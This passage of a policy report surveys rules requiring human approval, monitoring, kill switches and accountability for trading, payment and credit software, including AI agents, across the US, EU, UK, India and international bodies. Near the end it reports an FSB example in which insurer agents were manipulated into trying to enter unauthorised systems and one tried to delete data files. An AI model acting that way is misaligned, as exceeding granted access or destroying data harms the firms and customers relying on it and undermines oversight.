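| US shares and options | No | No, but surveillance staff must get immediate reports of trades | No explicit duty, but software must block orders over preset limits | The broker's chief executive certifies the controls every year |
| US futures | No | No | No explicit duty for traders, but the exchange must check every electronic order | The exchange reports significant disruptions to the regulator |
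| EU | No, but a person must authorise each algorithm before use | Yes, the trader in charge and separate risk staff | Yes, by cancelling all open orders at once | Senior managers approve a yearly self-assessment |
| UK | As in the EU | As in the EU | As in the EU | As in the EU, and a named senior manager is accountable |
| India, retail customers' algorithms | No | The broker monitors customers' connections | The exchange must be able to stop all orders from one algorithm | The broker |

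Regulators require firms to choose limits in advance and let software enforce them. None of these regimes requires a person to approve each order. Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so such a rule would have banned most electronic trading.

### The American market access rule

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended this by making every broker with access to an exchange responsible for checking the orders it lets through.

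The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen its own limits.

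The SEC's market access rule involves people before and after trades. They set the limits beforehand, and surveillance staff must receive a report as soon as a trade takes place. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC charged under it.

The financial checks exist to limit the broker's own losses, so they do little to stop a cascade. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 agents crashed a stock by each selling $30,000 of shares. An order of that size would pass almost any limit, and a customer who sells shares they fully own adds little to the broker's risk. A broker may set limits for a single stock "where appropriate", but the rule doesn't require the broker to add up what thousands of separate customers are selling.

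As of June 2026, the SEC was proposing to abolish Rule 611, which keeps exchanges from filling orders at worse prices than a rival is displaying. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the proposal includes matching amendments to the market access rule. The market access rule mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on an exchange's behalf, so the amendments should leave its main checks unchanged.

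### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires each broker to have a reasonable system of supervision (Rule 3110). It also requires staff who design or significantly change a trading algorithm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam.

FINRA has added no binding rule for AI agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. The next month, Ruppert, who oversees FINRA's regulatory operations, listed trade execution agents among the types that brokers were starting to explore in the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Ruppert added that the post created no new requirements.

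A year later, FINRA's advice was firmer. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported on 7 December that FINRA now suggests firms keep agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. FINRA also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, though that figure covers all uses, not only agents.

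The advice seems to be about agents that work for a broker, but by then several brokers had opened their trading systems to agents that work for customers.

### American futures markets

In 2015, the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, proposed Regulation AT, a much stricter set of rules that would have required some automated traders to register and given officials access to their source code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

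A separate rule requires the firms that clear futures trades to set risk limits for their customers and use software to check automated orders against those limits. The principles don't require a trader to monitor its own system or have a kill switch, though an exchange can require either in its own rules.

Putting the main duty on the exchange helps when similar programs sell together, because the exchange can observe orders from every firm. But the exchange does not know what a program is meant to do, so it can't tell a deliberate sale from a mistake of the same size.

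### The European Union's rules

EU law requires much more of people. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to prevent faulty orders and to keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, specifies how firms must do this.

Before trading starts, the firm must test an algorithm away from the live market. The tests must show that it does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working under stress and that staff can switch it off. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise its use, and again after any substantial update. The firm must at first limit the size and number of the algorithm's orders, how many securities it may trade and on how many exchanges.

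While a system is trading, software must check the price and size of every order and cap the number of messages the system sends. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff can release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, once the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, the trader could dismiss hundreds of alerts without anyone else's approval because the software gave warnings instead of blocking the order.

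The trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm losing $10 million a minute could lose about $830,000 in that time. Even a prompt alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody at Citigroup did.

A firm must have a kill switch ("kill functionality" in the regulation) that can stop trading immediately. Compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or have direct contact at all times with someone who can. Clearly assigning this power would have helped at Knight.

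**Afterwards.** Every year, the firm's risk staff assess its algorithms and controls in a report that senior managers have to approve.

### How the European rules fit AI

EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that this holds even if a person takes part in the decision. If a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and a program chooses when to buy each batch of 1,000, the rules apply. They do not apply if the program only picks the exchange. So a firm can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve what an AI agent proposes.

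ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026, also covers AI. It draws on a review of firms' order checks, carried out after the May 2022 fall in Nordic shares that coincided with Citigroup's mistaken order. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and supervisors should look at how firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the systems work.

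The briefing is non-binding guidance, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes. The duties in Article 17 and RTS 6 bind firms whether or not they use AI.

Language models make these duties harder to meet. A substantial update requires new tests and a new authorisation, but the company that supplies a model can change it without any action by the trading firm. The firm remains responsible for systems it buys from others, so it would have to keep using one version of the model or test again whenever the supplier changes it.

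The other difficulty is that each firm tests only its own algorithms. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* describes a duty to test algorithms so that they don't contribute to disorderly markets. One of Wang and Saxena's agents could pass this test alone, but no firm has to test how hundreds of them behave together.

Published designs for LLM trading agents fall well short of the European standard. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 designs they examined described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven had public code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. An EU firm using one of these designs would have to build the missing controls itself.

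### The United Kingdom

Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU, and the FCA's rulebook repeats the main duties of Article 17. The FCA fined Citigroup partly for breaking one of them, the duty to have effective limits and to prevent erroneous orders.

The British rules go further in holding individuals responsible for failures. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named senior manager is accountable for each important part of a firm's business, and the FCA can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Firms have also had to confirm each year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

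In August 2025, the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found good practice as well as gaps. Some compliance teams lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. Some yearly self-assessments left out detail or whole requirements, and records of testing were incomplete. Some firms' monitoring for market abuse had not kept pace with the growth of their trading.

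These firms mostly used conventional algorithms. A compliance officer who can't question a colleague's code will find it even harder to question a model whose behaviour comes from training, and would lack the information needed to use their authority to object.

The FCA does not plan to write rules specifically for AI, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait-and-see" and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on accountability. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's Mills Review then found the existing framework sound and ruled out a separate AI rulebook. The review promised a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, found no direct reference in the review to trading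 by agents.

On 24 November, the FCA set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a firm's duties stay with the firm and its senior managers when it uses an agent. This restates existing law, so it establishes who is accountable within a firm but not what that person must do differently when an agent replaces a conventional program.

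### India's rules for retail algorithms

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has written rules for ordinary customers who trade through their own or somebody else's program, a case that American and European rules barely address. SEBI issued its rules in February 2025, postponed them more than once, and set 1 April 2026 as the date for all brokers to comply.

A customer's program must connect using a key and an internet address that the broker has approved. Every automated order carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange must be able to stop all orders with a given identifier. The broker must monitor the connections for prohibited activity and handle customers' complaints. If another company supplies the algorithm, the law treats that company as the broker's agent, so the broker can't pass responsibility to it.

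SEBI also classes an algorithm as a "black box" if users can't see and reproduce its logic. A company that offers black boxes has to register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining each algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A language model comes close to meeting this definition, but it is unclear whether the maker of a general-purpose model would count as a provider of trading algorithms.

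Customers who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send orders faster than a threshold the exchanges set at ten a second. An LLM agent is too slow to reach that threshold. Its orders would still carry a generic identifier, so an exchange could measure the amount of automated retail trading but couldn't tell how many of the programs ran on the same model.

### Who is responsible for a customer's agent

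Outside India, nearly all of these duties fall on financial firms. A customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is not a financial firm. The agent's developer does not work for the broker either, so FINRA's rules on supervising staff and registering algorithm designers don't cover the developer. Robinhood's terms show where this leaves each role in the United States:

| Role | Customer | Broker | AI developer |
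|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each order | Yes by default, but can switch approval off | No duty | No duty |
| Watch live | Responsible under the terms | Looks for fraud, but says it does not monitor agents | No clear duty |
| Stop trading | Can disconnect the agent | Can disable the agent, and has to keep orders within limits | No clear duty |
| Answer afterwards | Bears the losses | Answers for its own controls | Unsettled |

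The customer therefore holds most of the duties that a European trading firm would divide among a trader, a risk team and senior managers. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* disclaims supervision by the company but also advertises agents built into Robinhood's own app. An agent is easier to describe as a third party's tool when the customer brings it from elsewhere than when it is built into the app.

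Robinhood has some safeguards. An agent can read data on all of a customer's accounts but can place trades only in a separate one, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. This caps the money at stake even if the customer is asleep. Robinhood also told Adoni that it looks for fraud and that its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. Other brokers have introduced separate accounts too, or blocked agents from customers' crypto wallets.

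These checks protect the customer's other money and help settle disputes. None of them tests how an agent behaves when prices fall, or counts how many agents are about to make the same trade. Adoni found that Claude works with nine of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, so one model may be placing orders at many brokers.

The activity is growing. Robinhood figures cited by Finder show that about 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, an average of around $8,000 per account. Agents can now also trade crypto and buy options, which can lose all their value after a modest move in the share price.

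A broker can't use its terms to escape its own legal duties. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) points out that American regulators have said their rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. An agent's order therefore needs the same checks as a person's. But American retail brokers often send orders to large trading firms instead of an exchange. If a trading firm then sends an order on to an exchange, the market access rule applies to that firm, whose customer is the broker. The firm's limits for the broker will be large enough for the orders of millions of people, and the firm may not know which orders came from agents.

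Europe has a similar gap. An agent that chooses the time, price or size of an order appears to meet the definition of algorithmic trading. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks current rules could cover some of these cases. But Article 17 places its duties on investment firms and members of exchanges. If a household's agent makes all the choices and the broker only passes on the order, perhaps no one is required to test the agent or monitor it in real time.

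Aristidou also warns brokers that "the AI did it" will not excuse poor surveillance if an agent manipulates a market. She expects the first problem in a dispute to be working out what happened. That would require a record of the customer's instructions, the data the agent received, the version of the model and every warning or block. Robinhood's comparison of requests and trades provides part of this record, but much of the agent's reasoning takes place on the AI developer's computers.

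### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about trading by customers' AI agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, what liability AI developers have, and whether the SEC had required limits on order sizes or funding. They also asked whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

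One question is when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* describes a human precedent, services in which a third party sends trading instructions straight to a customer's brokerage account, and warns investors about unregistered providers. An AI agent does much the same thing, but the developer of a general-purpose model sells access to the model, and the customer tells it what to trade. American law defines an adviser partly as someone who is paid to give advice about securities, and a subscription that also covers recipes and computer code does not clearly fit that definition.

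The letter urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology. The SEC had withdrawn the proposal in June 2025, so no one has duties under it.

The signers asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that it had found no public reply. Speaking about new technology in general, SEC chairman Paul Atkins warned in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that an SEC that is too slow, too rigid or too suspicious of novelty can suffocate innovation. His remarks suggest little appetite for new restrictions, but they leave unclear whether brokers must monitor their customers' agents.

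## What rules on payments, credit and AI models require of people

Trading law lets software send orders that nobody has approved. Payment law in the EU and Britain requires the payer to approve each electronic payment, with exceptions. In lending and bank supervision, people mostly step in before a decision, when a bank approves a model, or afterwards, when a customer objects.

| Rules | Approve each action? | Watch live? | Be able to stop it? | Answer for it afterwards? |
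|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, EU and UK | Usually the payer, but one approval can cover many later payments | No, software screens for fraud | The payer can cancel a mandate, and the bank can refuse a suspicious payment | The bank refunds unauthorised payments, and the payer bears most other losses |
| Automated decisions about individuals, EU | Yes, unless an exception applies | No | No, but the customer can ask a person to review the decision | The lender |
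| High-risk AI, EU, from December 2027 | No | Yes, trained staff | Yes | The developer and the lender |
| Bank models, UK | No, but people approve each model | Regular checks | The bank can restrict a model or stop using it | A named senior manager |
| Financial Stability Board practices, voluntary | Only above risk-based triggers | Depends on the risk | Yes | The firm |

### How a payer approves a payment

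Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which Britain kept after Brexit, a bank must normally use strong customer authentication when a customer pays electronically. The customer has to provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as their phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

For an online payment, the approval must also specify one amount and one payee. If a criminal changes a £40 payment to a bookshop into a £4,000 payment to another account, the approval no longer matches and the payment fails. The customer sees both details before approving, so the approval is a meaningful human check if they read them.

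An AI agent cannot pass a fingerprint check, but a customer could give it their password and let it read the codes sent to their phone. The bank would then have no evidence that the customer had agreed to a particular payment, and the customer would probably be breaking the bank's terms.

Some payments don't need this check. In the EU, a bank can skip it for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five such payments in a row or spent €100 in total. It can also skip it for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for low-risk payments of up to €500 if its fraud rate is low enough. An agent that buys groceries could sometimes pay without its owner's approval, but the bank may ask for it anyway.

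### Paying later under a mandate

A spending mandate is more dependable. The customer authenticates once to approve a set of limits, and later payments within those limits don't need new approval.

Subscriptions already work this way. The customer authenticates an agreement with a shop, which later charges their card. Because the shop starts each payment, the customer doesn't have to authenticate again. If the agreement didn't give an exact amount and the charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, they can claim a refund within eight weeks. This arrangement suits an agent that always buys from the same shop better than one that compares many.

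British banks also offer variable recurring payments from a bank account. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and for each month or other period, and a licensed payment company can start payments within those limits. The nine largest banks must support this for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts. To start these payments, the developer of a general-purpose model would have to get a licence or work with a company that has one.

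Sweeping mandates could remove the last human step before a deposit run. If 100,000 customers of one bank had each approved transfers of up to £5,000 a day to an account elsewhere, and their agents all reacted to the same bad news, the bank could lose £500 million of deposits in a day. This could happen through payments the customers approved months earlier, with every mandate working as intended, because the limits apply to each customer separately and not to the total.

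### One agent payment, step by step

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with more than 60 other companies taking part. It uses digitally signed documents that a shop and a bank can check, so they don't have to trust an agent's account of what its owner wanted. In the original design, a customer who wants a train ticket to Edinburgh for at most £60 could buy it as follows:

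1. The agent turns the request into an "intent mandate", which states what to buy, the highest price and when the permission expires.
2. The customer reads the mandate and signs it with a digital key on their phone.
3. The agent finds a ticket for £55. The seller signs the offer, which commits it to that ticket at that price.
4. If the customer is available, they sign the offer too. Otherwise, the agent accepts it under the intent mandate. A seller that is unsure whether the offer fits the mandate can ask the customer to confirm.
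5. The card network and the customer's bank receive a "payment mandate", which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the customer to authenticate.
6. If there is a dispute later, the signed documents show what each side agreed to.

Customers approve the actual purchase if they are present, but only a description of it beforehand if they are absent. The signature would show that an absent customer accepted a £60 limit, but not whether they would have refused a ticket with three changes of train.

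An intent mandate also fits current European law poorly, because it may name neither the seller nor the final price. *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, argues that strong customer authentication is unsuited to agents that make many payments, because legislators designed it for payments that people start themselves.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

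Who bears the loss from a payment depends mainly on whether the payer consented to it. If they didn't, their bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day, though they may have to bear the first £35 (€50 in the EU), or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. If they did consent, the bank has met its obligation by paying, even if the purchase was foolish.

With the £60 train ticket, that would probably lead to these results in Britain:

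| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief takes over the agent and buys £500 of gift cards | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays £55 for a ticket on the wrong day | The customer, unless the seller or the agent's developer compensates them |
| The agent pays £90, although the mandate held by the bank has a £60 limit | The bank, because the customer never consented to that payment |
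| The agent pays £90, and the £60 limit was only in the customer's instructions to the agent | Unclear, because the bank may have had a valid approval |
| A fake seller tricks the agent into making a bank transfer | Unclear, because the British refund rules for such scams assume that the criminal deceived a person |

A limit therefore protects the customer better if the bank holds and enforces it. It also works better technically, because a confused agent can ignore its instructions but can't change the bank's software.

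Under Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who gives another person access to their account is responsible for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear whether software counts as a person under this rule. If it does, a customer could be liable for every transfer an agent made before the customer noticed a problem and told the bank.

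### The UK Treasury's consultation

On 14 July 2026, Britain's Treasury opened a consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, in which it acknowledged that existing payment rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", as Pinsent Masons reported. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026) lists the main questions about agents, which are whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments still suit payments that an agent starts or manages. The Treasury also proposed a legal right of access to support variable recurring payments.

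The consultation closed on 6 October. As of that month, nothing had changed for firms, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026).

The government wants to move technical requirements from legislation into the FCA's rulebook. Core consumer protections would remain in legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). The government had already decided to move the rules on strong customer authentication, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026). The FCA could then change how a customer approves an agent's payments without new legislation.

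Banks also want answers about liability and delegation. Liang (2026) reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, had called for clearer rules on digital identity checks. Later in October, the FCA said it planned a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

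In its November guidance, the FCA was most concerned about agents that don't just give information but also start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms have to work out which of these activities need a licence, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The FCA added that a product might not need a licence at launch but could need one later as it changes. A shopping assistant, for example, might later offer its users a loan.

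### Automated credit decisions

Changing a credit limit is also a form of actuation, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection when the change is automated. They have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

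A lender can still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the customer, if the customer has explicitly agreed, or if another law allows it. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, can give their own view and can contest the decision. A person then usually gets involved only after the decision, and only if the customer asks.

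Lenders might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied the score, while the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when an employee signs the decision, if the lender in practice follows the score.

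Britain has since loosened its own version. A 2025 law lets firms make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and allow them to contest the result, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a token signature doesn't count as human involvement there either.

These rights protect individuals one at a time. If an agent lowered the limits of 50,000 cardholders overnight and 2% objected, staff would have 1,000 cases to review, and the other 49,000 limits would stay lower. Companies and hedge funds don't have these rights, because the GDPR covers only natural persons. A bank's program could therefore cut a fund's credit and force it to sell assets, and the fund would have no right to human review.

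### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. In finance, these uses are assessing an individual's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. Trading, payments and lending to companies aren't classed as high-risk, so the Act doesn't require human oversight of a trading agent, even though a trading agent could do more damage to a market than a credit-scoring system could.

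Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the lender or insurer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties closely match the information and authority that a meaningful human boundary needs, but they are less clear about how much time an overseer must have. If a system decides 10,000 applications a day, an overseer might satisfy the wording by watching overall results, with no chance to consider any single application before the applicant gets an answer.

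The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them for credit and insurance until 2 December 2027. So as of December 2026, no European lender yet had to meet Article 14. Systems in use before the new date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to introduce new systems early.

### Models inside banks

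Bank supervisors have long worried about models, the calculations banks use to estimate losses, prices or risks. Their usual remedy is independent validation, in which someone who didn't build the model tests it, questions its assumptions and can recommend against using it.

American banks did this under 2011 guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced it with guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators described as new and changing quickly. If an agent uses an ordinary credit-risk model before changing a customer's credit limit, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. The bank still has a general duty to operate safely, but that duty doesn't specify who must approve or monitor the agent.

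The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. This would make sense for an agent that summarises documents, but it offers little guidance on an agent that makes thousands of small payments, each low-risk by itself.

British supervisors took a broader approach in their model-risk principles, SS1/23, which have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The banks must keep a list of their models, rank them by importance and complexity, have them independently validated and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. The Bank of England says it wrote the principles without reference to a particular technology but deliberately included factors that matter for AI.

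An agent is still hard to validate by these methods. A validator can compare a model's forecast of defaults with the defaults that follow. But if an agent cuts a company's credit line and the company then fails, the validator may not be able to tell whether the agent predicted the failure correctly or caused it.

Under the senior managers regime, regulators can also penalise individuals over technology that somebody else built. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier of a new computer system, whose launch in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. A manager whose bank rents its agents from an AI company could face a similar case.

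The FCA's Mills Review left this regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), although the FCA will review which activities need a licence. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's forecast for 2030, in which people gradually stop doing tasks themselves and instead set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. No British case has yet tested what counts as "reasonable steps" for a manager in that position. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' trials of AI.

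In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, MAS, proposed guidelines that cover all types of AI at all financial institutions and explicitly name agents. They would require a firm to list its uses of AI and rank each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Human oversight would depend on that ranking. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's risks.

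### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The most detailed international advice on agents comes from the FSB, which published its final report on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the FSB's 12 recommended practices. Four concern the whole firm: oversight by senior leaders, clear accountability, management of AI risks, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight concern each use of AI: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

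The practices are voluntary, and a large bank that uses AI for critical work may need more of them than a small firm that uses it to draft letters. According to Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the June draft to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI models, though some of the practices would help.

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) described several forms of human oversight. For highly autonomous agents, it suggested a "human in command", who decides how much freedom an agent gets and sets its limits without approving each step. A kill switch could shut an agent down or gradually return its work to people. Customers should be able to appeal decisions such as a refused loan.

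The draft also suggested that firms could keep agents from reaching payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out each transaction. Firms could give every agent its own identifier, record its important intermediate steps, and restrict its contact with other agents until they are confident that it is safe. They could also test how agents interact with each other, before and after starting to use them. Few of the binding rules for trading or banking require such tests, which a firm can usually run only with its own agents or copies of others.

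The FSB's final report strengthened the advice on agents. The Express Tribune reported that the FSB did so because of responses to the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents. The report called for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses, alongside the risk-based triggers for human approval. A bank might require human approval for any payment over $1 million, any new payee or any action outside the agent's original task.

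Approval rules triggered by market conditions could create more reviews than a bank's staff can handle. Suppose a bank's agents must ask for approval whenever markets are unusually volatile, and 2,000 payments reach that trigger within an hour. If each review takes three minutes, the bank needs 100 people to keep up. With 20 people, most of the payments would be late, and other banks waiting for that money might delay their own. A safety measure at one bank could then start the kind of gridlock described earlier. Banks could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which payments to review first and which to let through.

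The FSB also removed its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", with controls adapted from human resources. In the final text, it warns that agents don't reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager can trust an experienced employee with a vague instruction partly because the employee understands what the firm would never want, and an agent may lack that understanding. In one of the report's examples, a life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

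### How the Bank of England's position changed

For several years, the Bank of England was confident that existing rules were adequate for AI. In 2022, the Bank and the FCA asked firms how their rules applied to AI, and many replied that they saw no regulatory barrier to using it safely. This was weak evidence that the rules were adequate, because firms that want to use AI have little reason to ask for more restrictions.

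In January 2026, the Treasury Committee also criticised the Bank for its "wait-and-see" approach. The committee asked for stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks and wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime by the end of the year. Once the Treasury designates a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, the regime lets regulators oversee it.

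Breeden replied for the Bank of England on 1 April, rejecting the criticism and describing existing regulation as flexible and effective. She agreed that stress tests were useful, listed the Bank's own work, including the simulations of herding, and promised to keep the neutral approach under review. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also asked for further work on agents in payments and markets.

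Breeden sounded less confident three months later, in the June speech. Breeden called relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic", conceded that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. Breeden explained that AI had advanced faster than the Bank expected that spring, so the change seems to reflect new evidence about the technology more than the committee's arguments.

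By November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was also warning in its record that as agents do more complex work with little human involvement, they become more likely to act against the intentions of their developers and users. The committee wanted monitoring, strong controls on what agents can access, and rigorous testing of models by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It thought the critical third parties regime would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI.

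The Bank has not abandoned its earlier approach, though. The committee still thought existing rules might help as banks come to depend on AI companies, and it wanted any intervention to be proportionate. From March 2027, firms will have to report more about the suppliers they depend on, which should show regulators where many firms rely on the same supplier. As of early December 2026, the Bank had no binding rule on what a person must do when a bank gives an agent more freedom.

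### The case for technology-neutral rules

A technology-neutral rule sets the same duty whatever tool a firm uses. Its supporters can point to Knight Capital and Citigroup, which lost large sums through conventional software. A limit on orders or payments would have helped in both cases, and no one would have had to decide whether the software counted as AI. A firm could also avoid an AI-only rule by using an older program that was just as dangerous.

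Rules that name a technology can also leave gaps. The American model guidance now excludes agents because regulators considered them too new, while Britain's technology-neutral principles can apply to any model that fits their definition. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention trading. Legislators agreed on the list in 2023, before brokers opened customers' accounts to agents.

Detailed rules written too early may require the wrong thing. If regulators had required a person to approve every agent payment in 2026, many people might have clicked "approve" without checking. Early evidence is also limited, as few British financial firms give agents broad autonomy and nobody has linked an agent to a market-wide crash or a bank run. A strict rule could delay useful services, such as agents that catch fraud or move savings to a better account.

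British regulators have mostly accepted these arguments. The FCA told the Treasury Committee in late 2025 that its approach remained technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

A rule can be neutral about technology and still depend on a person being present. The rules on strong customer authentication don't mention AI or any other kind of software, but they work only if a person is there to approve the payment with a fingerprint or password. The rules on payment scams were written for cases where a criminal deceives a person. By contrast, a limit on order size works the same way whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sends the order.

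Neutral rules also usually apply only to licensed firms, so a customer's own agent can leave the same gap at a bank as at a broker. Regulators would have to decide whether the agent's developer needs a licence, because rewording the bank's duties wouldn't close the gap. This is one reason the FCA's review of its boundaries matters.

Even firms that favour the existing rules disagree about how much clarification they need. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, by the British industry group TheCityUK, reports that some of the group's members want the FCA to publish examples of how the rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Others want clarification only for problems that the FCA has clearly defined and shown to exist. Waiting for such evidence works well for consumer complaints, which build up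 gradually, but a bank run could be over in an hour, and the first clear evidence of the problem might be the run itself.

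## Circuit breakers, kill switches and other limits that act without a person

An automatic limit can stop a run of orders before anyone knows what is causing it. People have to choose the limit beforehand, though, and a badly chosen one can make a fall in prices worse.

### Where each limit acts

| Where it acts | Information it uses | What triggers it | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
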